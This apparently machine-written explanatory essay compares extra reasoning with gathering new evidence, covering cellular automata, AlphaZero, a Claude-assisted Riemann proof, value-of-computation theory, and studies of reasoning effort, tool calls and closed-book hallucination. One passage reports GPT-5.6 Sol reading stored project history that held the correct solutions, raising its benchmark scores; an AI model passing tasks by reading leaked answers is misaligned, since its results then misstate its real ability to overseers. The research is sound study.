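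The clearest demonstration uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells and applied a rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

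Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's state, so 48 steps only slide the row sideways. The models learned this quickly, and the estimates of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress. The final rows were indistinguishable from random data for them, with maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the error kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computation. The models learned a lot of structure, though part of the result still appeared random.

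A reasoner who can carry out all 48 steps has no uncertainty about the final row under any of the three rules, because the rule and the starting row determine it exactly. The rules are also about equally simple to write down, but they differ in whether a limited learner can find shortcuts. So when a learner lacks computation, modestly more of it won't necessarily help. A little more effort improved accuracy slightly with rule 54 but not at all with rule 30.

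The direction of inference also matters. With only 8 steps of rule 30, the models learned to predict forwards as well as possible but remained worse than an ideal reasoner at working backwards. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues found that models given the final position of a chess game, which then had to predict the moves that led to it, made larger errors than models that saw the moves first. But with enough computing power, they also extracted more structure. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder task forces a model to develop a richer understanding of the board.

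### Chess and mathematical proofs

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human from the rules alone, without studying human games. It played against itself, using a neural network to evaluate positions and a search to look ahead from them. It then trained the network on the moves the search selected and on the results of the games, which made the next search better.

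Finzi and colleagues present AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. The rules and the training method are short, so by the usual measures the finished network contains hardly any information. Yet it takes up megabytes and has knowledge of openings, tactics and strategy that nobody gave it. Their explanation is that the usual measures assume an observer with unlimited computation, who could rerun the training instantly. For anyone else, having the results of thousands of hours of computation is very different from having only the rules and the training method.

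The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A player who knows the rules therefore has all the information needed to find the best move, and any failure to find it is due to insufficient computation. But the rules don't determine which mistakes a particular opponent is likely to make. To set traps for that opponent, a program would need data from some of their games.

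In a more recent example from mathematics, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had developed it with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. This has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues had used the hypothesis as an example of a claim that mathematicians had evidence for but could not prove.

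Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude developed the arguments, eventually going well beyond what Alpöge could follow. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its theorem library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later.

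The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used no new observations. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof and found that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An ideal reasoner starting from those axioms would have been certain of the hypothesis all along. In an earlier attempt that Anthropic described, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found another result about the zeta function. The axioms did not change between that attempt and the successful one, so the improvement came from better or longer reasoning.

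Claude relied on a lot of existing mathematics, which it had learned in training or could find in Mathlib. But those theorems also follow from axioms, so they are the stored results of other people's reasoning. The specialist who recognised an early sign of disease in the patient's file had a different kind of knowledge, because somebody had to learn it by observing patients.

### Why facts about the world are different

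A system can use more computation to find better answers without new evidence when its premises allow only one right answer and it can test possible answers without observing the world. It can then try more possibilities and discard the failures. Codebreaking with enough text, chess and theorem proving all meet these conditions. A wrong key produces gibberish, a bad strategy loses games, and Lean rejects a faulty proof. These tests don't require anyone to understand the answer. Lean's users checked the Riemann proof in a day, although the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it.

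Reasoning can sometimes recover facts about the world in the same way. For example, a codebreaker can work out what an enemy general wrote last night if the intercepted message is long enough. This is possible only because the intercepted text rules out every other message and the codebreaker already knows from reading English what it looks like. With only the first 15 letters, the codebreaker would find several possible readings and have no way to test which was right.

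The patient's file resembles the short message. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would miss the same six ill patients as the perfect reader if it had the same file and medical knowledge. Its proofs are good evidence that it can close computation gaps, but they are not evidence of how large the information gap is in medicine or any other field.

However powerful a reasoner is, it needs a starting state as well as the world's laws to simulate what happens. This applies even to the case Finzi and colleagues describe, in which a computer large enough to simulate the processes that produce natural data could in principle replace all of it with simulated data. Rule 15 is the easiest of the three automata to predict, yet someone who knows the rule but not the starting row faces 2⁶⁴ equally likely final rows. Seeing half of the starting cells would reveal half of the final ones, but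 no amount of computation would reveal the other 32.

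## Deciding whether to think more or to find out more

Before acting, a decision maker can think further about what it already knows or gather new evidence. Both usually take time or money. For example, a doctor deciding whether to spend an hour reading a file they already have or order a laboratory test can compare how much each would improve the treatment decision.

### Putting a price on thinking

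Two years after Howard showed how to put a value on information, Matheson (1968) did the same for calculation in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*. Using a bidding problem as his example, he compared several ways of analysing a decision, including random simulation and a complete analysis, by how much each would improve the decision. He included clairvoyance, or perfect information, in the same comparison.

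The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ EU(a|c)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c)

Here EU(a) is the payoff the reasoner currently expects from action a, and EU(a|c) is the payoff it will expect once it knows the result of c. The first term is the expected payoff of the best action after the computation, and the second is the same quantity before it. Apart from the cost, this is the formula for the value of information, with the result of a calculation in place of a new finding. If a computation could not change the choice, the first two terms cancel and only the cost is left, so the computation is a waste.

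Horvitz argued in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) that when delay is harmful, a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman imagined a computer advising on a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator at once, because delay could lead to cardiac arrest, but if her distress is mild, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The computer already has her symptoms but needs time to calculate the probability of respiratory failure from a network of 37 linked medical variables.

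Their method calculates an upper and a lower limit for this probability and gradually brings them closer together. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the gap between the limits halved every 36 seconds, from 1 at the start to about 0.25 after 72 seconds. Suppose a ventilator is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.3, and the limits after 72 seconds are 0.45 and 0.7. The exact probability is still unknown, but it must be above 0.3, so further calculation would only delay treatment. The computer should stop even earlier if the expected improvement in the decision from calculating further is smaller than the expected harm from waiting.

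*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applies the idea to every step of a game-playing program's search. The program repeatedly takes the search step with the highest net value, and makes its move when no step has a positive net value. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) tests an improved version on the board game Othello. That version won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, while examining about one-sixtieth as many positions.

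Later work on metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, has mostly followed the definition Russell and Wefald gave in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises it, the value of a computation is the improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The formula above is the special case in which the reasoner acts immediately after c.

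### Reading the file or ordering a test

Suppose we deduct 3 points for reading the patient's file and 15 for a perfect test, which shows for certain whether the patient is ill. The doctor already has the file, so reading it is a computation, while the test brings new evidence. The table gives the expected result after these deductions, along with the results if the deduction for the test were only 5.

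| The doctor | Before costs | Net, test costs 15 | Net, test costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| reads the file | 21.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| orders the test | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| does both | 30 | 12 | 22 |

If the test costs 15, the doctor should read the file and skip the test, even though the test is more accurate. If the test costs 5, the doctor should order it and not read the file. The two options are equally good when the test costs 11.8.

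Reading the file and also ordering the test is never best here, because reading the file reduces what the test can add from 28 to 8.8. Testing only some patients after reading the file doesn't help either, since the test is then worth about 9.0 for a patient who looks ill and 8.7 for one who looks healthy, both below its price of 15.

Reading first would make more sense if the file sorted patients into clear and doubtful cases. Suppose it settled the diagnosis for 80 patients in every hundred and held no useful information about the other 20, who still had a 30% chance of illness. Reading alone would then net 21.4. Reading and then testing only the doubtful patients would net 24, even with the test at 15, because the doctor would order only 20 tests per hundred patients.

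Cheaper reasoning also changes the value of gathering more evidence. If an AI system could read the original file perfectly at no cost, the doctor would order the test only if it cost less than about 9, rather than 11.8.

### Substitutes and complements

The file and the test are substitutes, meaning that having one lowers the value of the other. To check whether any computation C and any piece of evidence E are substitutes, compare their values before costs. They are substitutes if

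V(C and E) < V(C) + V(E)

and complements if the left side is larger. In the example, both together are worth 28, while their separate values add up to 19.2 + 28 = 47.2. The order doesn't matter. Reading the file takes 19.2 off the value of the test, and having the test result takes 19.2 off the value of reading the file, which is then worth nothing.

Raw data and the analysis it needs are complements. Suppose recording a patient's heartbeat for a day costs the hospital 5, and analysing the recording with a program costs 4. Nobody can interpret the recording without the program, and the program needs the recording, so each is worth 0 alone. If together they are as accurate as the file, they are worth 19.2, or 10.2 after costs. Intercepting an enemy's messages and breaking the code are complements for the same reason.

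The same computation and evidence can be substitutes in one situation and complements in another. An example is the file and the second test that was as accurate as the file, with independent errors. When the initial probability of illness is 30%, each is worth 19.2 alone and the two are worth about 21.5 together, so they are substitutes. When the initial probability is 70%, a patient whose file looks healthy still has a 34% chance of being ill. That is above the break-even point of 28.6%, so the doctor would treat everyone regardless of the file, and the file alone is worth 0. The test alone is worth 0 for the same reason. But if both point to good health, the chance of illness falls to 10% and the doctor should not treat. Together they are worth about 6.9, so they are complements.

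As a rough guide, thinking and evidence are substitutes when either could settle the same doubt, and complements when neither would change the decision without the other. Better AI reasoning can therefore make new information less valuable or more valuable. A further test becomes less valuable if the AI can work out the same answer from the file, but the heartbeat recording becomes more valuable if the AI can analyse it and nobody could before.

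### Why judging one step at a time stops too early

A reasoner who considers only the next step undervalues complements. In the 70% case, suppose reading the file and ordering the second test each cost 2. Each alone has a net value of 0 − 2 = −2, so this reasoner does neither and treats everyone. A better plan is to read the file, then order the test only for the 41% of patients whose file looks healthy. This plan gains 6.9 per patient on average and costs 2.8, so the reasoner misses a net gain of 4.1.

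Russell and Wefald's Othello program used this one-step method, which values each step as if it were the last, although they showed that this assumption does not hold in general. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends more computation, the ideal policy also continues. However, the one-step rule sometimes stops too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a reasoner's mind.

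One experiment compared several rules on a choice among 25 options, each with an unknown chance of success. The reasoner could simulate any option before choosing, but each simulation carried a penalty. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so it stopped improving even when the penalty was lowered. A rule that considered any number of further simulations, but of only one option at a time, did better than every other rule tested.

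Even an ideal reasoner that looks ahead does a limited amount of thinking. Hay and colleagues proved that its average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the original patient example, with steps that cost 2 each, the limit is 28/2 = 14 steps on average.

In a single case, however, an ideal reasoner can spend more than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another is equally likely to have a success rate of one-third or two-thirds. The reasoner pays for simulations of the second option. If successes and failures keep evening out, the reasoner keeps returning to its initial beliefs. If a simulation was worth buying at the start, it still is after each tie, because the money already spent can't be recovered.

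A perfect rule for choosing what to compute would have to account for every sequence of computations and every possible result. Tuisov (2027) notes in *Search as Computation Allocation* that this is generally as hard as the original problem. Practical systems therefore need a simpler method.

### Why removing the most uncertainty can be the wrong aim

One popular shortcut is to choose the computation expected to remove the most uncertainty, measured in bits. Tuisov proved that this shortcut can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value, even when the uncertainty is about which decision is best.

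Suppose the doctor has to choose a drug and an appointment time. Each patient tolerates only one of two drugs, the standard drug for 90% of patients and the alternative for the other 10%. Prescribing the wrong one loses 100 points. Patients are equally likely to prefer mornings or afternoons, and choosing the wrong time loses 1 point. The patient's records contain enough to work out both answers, but the doctor has time to work out only one.

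| The doctor works out | Uncertainty removed (bits) | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| the preferred time | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| the right drug | 0.47 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

A doctor who tries to remove as much uncertainty as possible works out the preferred appointment time instead of the drug, and gains one-twentieth as much. In Tuisov's general formula this fraction is ε/2q, where ε is the loss from the minor mistake relative to the major one, here 0.01, and q is the probability of the less likely drug, here 0.1. If the wrong appointment time lost only 0.01 points, the fraction would be one two-thousandth. The shortcut fails because bits don't measure how much is at stake, as Howard pointed out when he compared whale steak with a stock market crash.

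The number of bits a computation is expected to reveal sets an upper limit on its value. If the loss depends only on the facts those bits describe, a computation expected to remove a hundredth of a bit of uncertainty can be worth at most about 6% of the largest possible loss, before subtracting the resources it uses. An AI can therefore safely ignore computations that would reveal almost nothing, unless they make later ones possible, but it can't safely assume that the most informative computation is the most useful. The number of bits and the value agree exactly when the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the logarithmic one that Xu and colleagues used to define usable information.

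### How current systems choose how hard to think

Developers now let users adjust how much a model reasons. OpenAI offers levels of "reasoning effort" that can range from none to max, depending on the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much, and the user can set the general level of effort.

The effort level is a setting that some developers train models to follow, not a calculated value of computation. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of this training. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a budget for the problem, while Inkling's penalised every token, or fragment of text, that the model used. Inkling's training is closer to the theory because it balances the reward for success against the amount of reasoning. But neither method guarantees that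 a higher setting will do better on a particular problem.

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different levels of effort on mathematics problems, science questions and two sets of practical computing tasks. The models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but on tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on one set of computing tasks, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. These reversals are weak evidence that extra thinking made the model worse, because the models attempted each computing task only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

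Some of the apparent benefit of thinking more came from finding more information. In one set of programming tasks, the project's stored history contained the correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. Comparing effort levels can therefore overstate the benefit of reasoning, unless the model can reach the same information at every level.

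A model can also take more steps when it reasons less. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Switching reasoning off made these tasks 4.6 times as expensive.

Models that had to choose their own effort level from the task description alone did not consistently beat a random choice. A simple rule of starting at the lowest effort, and retrying at the highest only if an outside check found the answer wrong, worked better. On one set of computing tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83% to 89% and cut its costs by 17%, compared with always using the highest effort. But the rule allows a second attempt and relies on knowing whether the first one failed, which is new information. Many real tasks offer no such check.

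Models also have trouble dividing their effort between problems. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for the whole exam and a stated number of points for each question. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones, whereas an efficient reasoner would have favoured questions that offered many points for little work. On 20-question exams, the effort a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position but only 0.11 with its points. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions. Most of the models were small and open-weight, so the strongest current systems may do better.

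Training can improve this skill. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to decide whether it was worth attempting, which raised their scores under tight budgets. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added a separate step in which an agent decides what work to do next. This improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across three leading models and four benchmarks.

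### How current systems decide when to look something up

A model that can search the web or use a calculator has to decide when a tool is worth its cost. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives the condition for using one:

P(correct with tool) − P(correct from memory) > (λ/R) × (extra cost of tool)

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ converts the cost into the same units as the reward. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a search costs 5 cents more than answering from memory, the model should search only if searching raises its chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points. This is Howard's calculation for a decision with only two outcomes, right and wrong.

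Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared models' choices with this kind of standard. In one test, seven models described people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. If it had always made the choice that gave the better answer, it would have scored 0.94 and searched only 39% of the time. No real policy could be sure of reaching 0.94, because this standard chooses after both answers have been scored and so benefits from luck. But some models clearly chose badly. A Mistral model never searched and scored 0.70, when it would have scored 0.83 by always searching.

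Searching can also make a good answer worse, as it did in 32% of cases where another model, GPT-OSS-120B, already gave a good answer from memory. An ideal reasoner would have ignored unhelpful search results, as Good's theorem assumes.

Part of the problem is that models don't use the information in their internal states about their own limits. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed a tool, and these were generally more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), instructing models to avoid unnecessary calls, or to reason about the need first, gave only limited control. Even when a model needs help, the tool may not provide it, and Wu and colleagues could not reliably predict whether a call would improve the answer.

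In theory, a system would compare another minute of reasoning with a web search on a single scale, as the doctor compared the file with the test. In practice, users usually set the effort without saying what a correct answer is worth, and the system has no reliable estimate of what either option would add. Experience alone doesn't easily provide one because, as *ToolGate* (2026) points out, a system that makes a tool call never sees what would have happened without it. *PORA* (2026) deals with the same problem for reasoning by giving an agent two different allowances from the same starting point and comparing the results.

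## Language models that think longer without looking anything up

A simple way to test the ceiling in a real system is to take away a language model's search tool. The model then answers closed-book, using only the question and what it stored in training, so its information set stays the same however long it reasons. Researchers can then increase the test-time compute, the computation a trained model spends on one question, and see whether its answers improve.

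### Fourteen models and three sets of questions

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Zhao, Hooi and Ng ran this test on 14 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used three benchmarks. SimpleQA has short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric has questions of wide public interest, such as which hockey stadium in India is the highest. FRAMES questions usually combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

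The researchers lengthened each model's reasoning in whichever way it allowed. Six models, including GPT-5, had an effort setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a budget of thinking tokens. For five smaller open-weight models, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop, up to 12 times.

Accuracy was the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, and the hallucination ratio was the share it answered wrongly. The model declined to answer the rest. Most of the models had instructions to answer only if they were sure.

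Longer reasoning barely improved accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on every benchmark. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 percentage points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although their reasoning more than doubled in length. The two Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and then stopped improving. The smallest budget had often cut off their reasoning midway, so some of that gain came from letting them finish.

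Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. Between the shortest and longest reasoning, the hallucination ratio on SimpleQA rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Almost all (95%) of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini's ratio fell by 4.4 points, but in 93% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model declined to answer rather than answering correctly. So longer reasoning mostly changed how willing the models were to answer.

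gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, it considered several years and said it didn't know. At high effort, it tentatively suggested 2005, described seeing his name on a list of fellows that it had no way to look up, and then answered 2005. The correct year is 1993. In a typical wrong answer on SimpleQA, the model first mentioned its eventual answer 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort but only 17% at high effort, so most of the longer reasoning came after it had thought of the wrong answer.

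Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. Accuracy again changed little for most models, but hallucinations fell for all five, mainly because the most common response was more often "I don't know." A model that is guessing probably gives different answers on different attempts, so comparing them reveals its uncertainty. If wrong answers are harmful, this method improves the expected result even though the model has no new information.

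### Facts that follow no pattern

Some facts can't be worked out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls these arbitrary facts. They are answers to questions where every possible answer is equally likely to be correct and the answers to other questions give no clue. Birthdays are an example, because learning a million other people's birthdays doesn't help with the next one. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

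DeepSeek-V3 also failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered either 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the only D. The question contains all the information needed to count the letters, so DeepSeek-V3's failure was a computation gap. Reasoning could not have worked out a person's birthday in the same way, because a question asking for the date doesn't contain the information needed to answer it.

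Kalai and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how often a model will get arbitrary facts wrong after the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. The limit assumes the model's probabilities match real frequencies, and a model can avoid the errors by saying "I don't know".

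Developers who want high scores on the usual tests have little reason to train models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer. On such a test, even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

### The limit on what reasoning can add

Zhao and colleagues used arbitrary facts to explain why longer reasoning helped so little. Let c be the question, A the correct answer, p̂ the trained model, T the transcript of everything the model writes while working on the question, and R̂ its final response. For any given question, these form a chain:

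A → p̂ → T → R̂

The correct answer can affect the transcript only through the trained model, because the model had no contact with the facts after training. Each piece of reasoning depends only on the question, the text so far, the fixed model and chance. The final response then depends only on the question, the transcript and chance. By the data processing inequality, which also limited what a doctor could learn from the patient's file,

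I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

The last term is the information the trained model contains about the correct answer, and the response can't contain more. The theorem applies to a single long chain of reasoning, many attempts followed by a vote, and methods that inspect the probabilities the model assigns to different answers.

Fano's inequality converts this limit on information into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely answers and we measure information in bits,

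P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + 1) / log₂ m

A birthday has 365 possible dates, and log₂ 365 is about 8.51. A model with no stored information about the date must be wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/8.51 = 0.88. With 3 bits of stored information, the minimum is 1 − 4/8.51 = 0.53.

The true error rate can be much higher than these minimums. With no information, a model would be wrong 364 times in 365. Three bits might narrow the date to a period of six or seven weeks, but a model guessing a day within that period would still be wrong 98% of the time. Its error rate could get close to 0.53 only if the information took a more useful form, such as a single favoured date with a 47% chance of being right.

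The formula counts declining to answer as an error, but it also gives a minimum for hallucinations. When a model has no stored information about a set of questions, the bound limits its accuracy to 12%. A model that answers 40% of the questions must therefore hallucinate on at least 28% of the full set, and one that answers 80% must hallucinate on at least 68%. This explains why answering more questions without knowing more is harmful, but not why longer reasoning makes some models answer more. Zhao and colleagues observed that effect but did not derive it from the theory.

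### The same model with a search tool

If the limit comes from missing information, extra computation should help more once a model can search. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that involves finding obscure facts that meet several conditions. For one question, the model must name an animated film from the 1980s, given clues about a 2023 article on the film and a person with the same name as the article's author.

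With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without one, accuracy did not change even when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues describe the model as compute-limited with the search tool and information-limited without it. The first label can mislead, because a model that works longer with a search tool can also find more documents. Its best possible performance depends on what is in the searchable collection as well as what it stored in training, but it needs computation to reach the material in the collection. The improvement from 41.2% to 53.0% may therefore come from both better reasoning and more evidence.

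The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a similar contrast in longer conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%. Reasoning also reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning didn't necessarily help, because models that reasoned more gave longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

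### How thinking helps a model remember

Even without search, a little reasoning can be much better than none. Zhao and colleagues compared how models did with a modest amount of thinking and with none, either because thinking was switched off or because a minimal setting produced no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions that two of the models answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.

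| Model and benchmark | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | off | 20.1 | 24.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | on | 41.4 | 14.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | off | 14.6 | 10.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | on | 64.9 | 15.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | on | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | off | 8.3 | 64.3 | 27.4 |
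| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | on | 17.0 | 37.4 | 45.6 |

Gains on FRAMES are unsurprising because its questions take several steps. One asks who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of thinking budget after working out that she would have been born in 1958, and wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With twice the budget, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. It had each prime minister's dates stored but needed to work out which year to use.

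GPT-5's improvement on SimpleQA is harder to explain, because most of those questions are about a single fact. Its accuracy doubled, while the share of questions it attempted rose only from 45% to 56%, so more frequent guessing can't fully explain the gain. The model seems to have stored many answers that it couldn't produce immediately.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this explanation by separating facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it supply the missing piece without thinking. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it in both directions, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played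 at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Among models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of those the model didn't appear to have stored. We would expect this difference if thinking mainly helps a model find stored facts. The storage test is imperfect because the passage may contain clues that help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that were hard to guess.

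*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated how thinking helps. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, with thinking on and off, and measured how often at least one was correct. Thinking raised this rate for all three models on both sets of questions. This measure can reward lucky guesses, since 100 different guesses at a birthday would include the right date 27% of the time. But thinking also improved the models' accuracy on a single attempt.

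Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain all of the improvement. On the first set, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

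The content of the reasoning also mattered. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly with thinking switched off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off again and gave the model the facts it had listed, except the statement that answered the question. It still answered correctly, but it named the seventh king when they replaced the facts with filler of similar length. Recalling related facts apparently made the answer easier to retrieve.

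The same process can lead to a wrong answer if the model recalls something false. On the first set of questions, the final answer was correct in 41% of attempts where every recalled fact was true, but in only 26% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions probably make both false recall and wrong answers more likely, but a gap remained between attempts at the same question with and without false facts. Keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, the researchers used web searches to check those facts, so this gain depends on information from outside the model.

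All these results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' theorem. If a model stored a fact in training, the fact is already part of its information set, and a failure to recall it is a computation gap. Thinking can make the fact usable, as decryption makes a message readable, but it doesn't change I(A; p̂ | c). If the model stored nothing about the answer, thinking has nothing to retrieve.

The flat accuracy curves don't show that the models had reached their ceilings, because Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much information each model held about each answer. In their recall experiments, Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all of the facts but still failed to recall 11–12% of them, even with thinking. At least some of the knowledge that models seem to lack is therefore stored in them, but current ways of reasoning fail to retrieve it.

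Better methods may help models recall more of the facts they have stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling models to "think step-by-step" improved their recall of facts but not their performance in mathematics. The gain was only 1.1 to 1.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B, but it suggests that models don't automatically reason about stored facts as well as they can, perhaps because developers have trained them more heavily on mathematical reasoning.

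### More training or more thinking

A newer model may answer more questions correctly because it learned more facts in training, because it is better at recalling them, or both. Only learning more facts enlarges its information set. A larger model can also store more of the facts in its training data. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest. But the larger models also had more facts that they had stored but couldn't recall.

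Public test results from 2026 suggest that changing models still makes more difference than raising effort from the second-highest level to the highest. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the company Artificial Analysis, with 57% at extra-high effort and 56% at high effort. By early September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 67% at maximum effort and 66% one level below. Changing models added 10 points, while the last step in effort added one point for each model.

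Artificial Analysis' later version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Fable 5.1 again gained just one point from the last increase in effort, reaching 68%. These comparisons cover only the highest effort levels, where Zhao and colleagues' results suggest there would be little improvement. We also can't tell from them how much of the 10-point gain came from storing more facts, because GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from different companies and may differ in how well they recall what they know.

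Newer models can also get more answers right by attempting more questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

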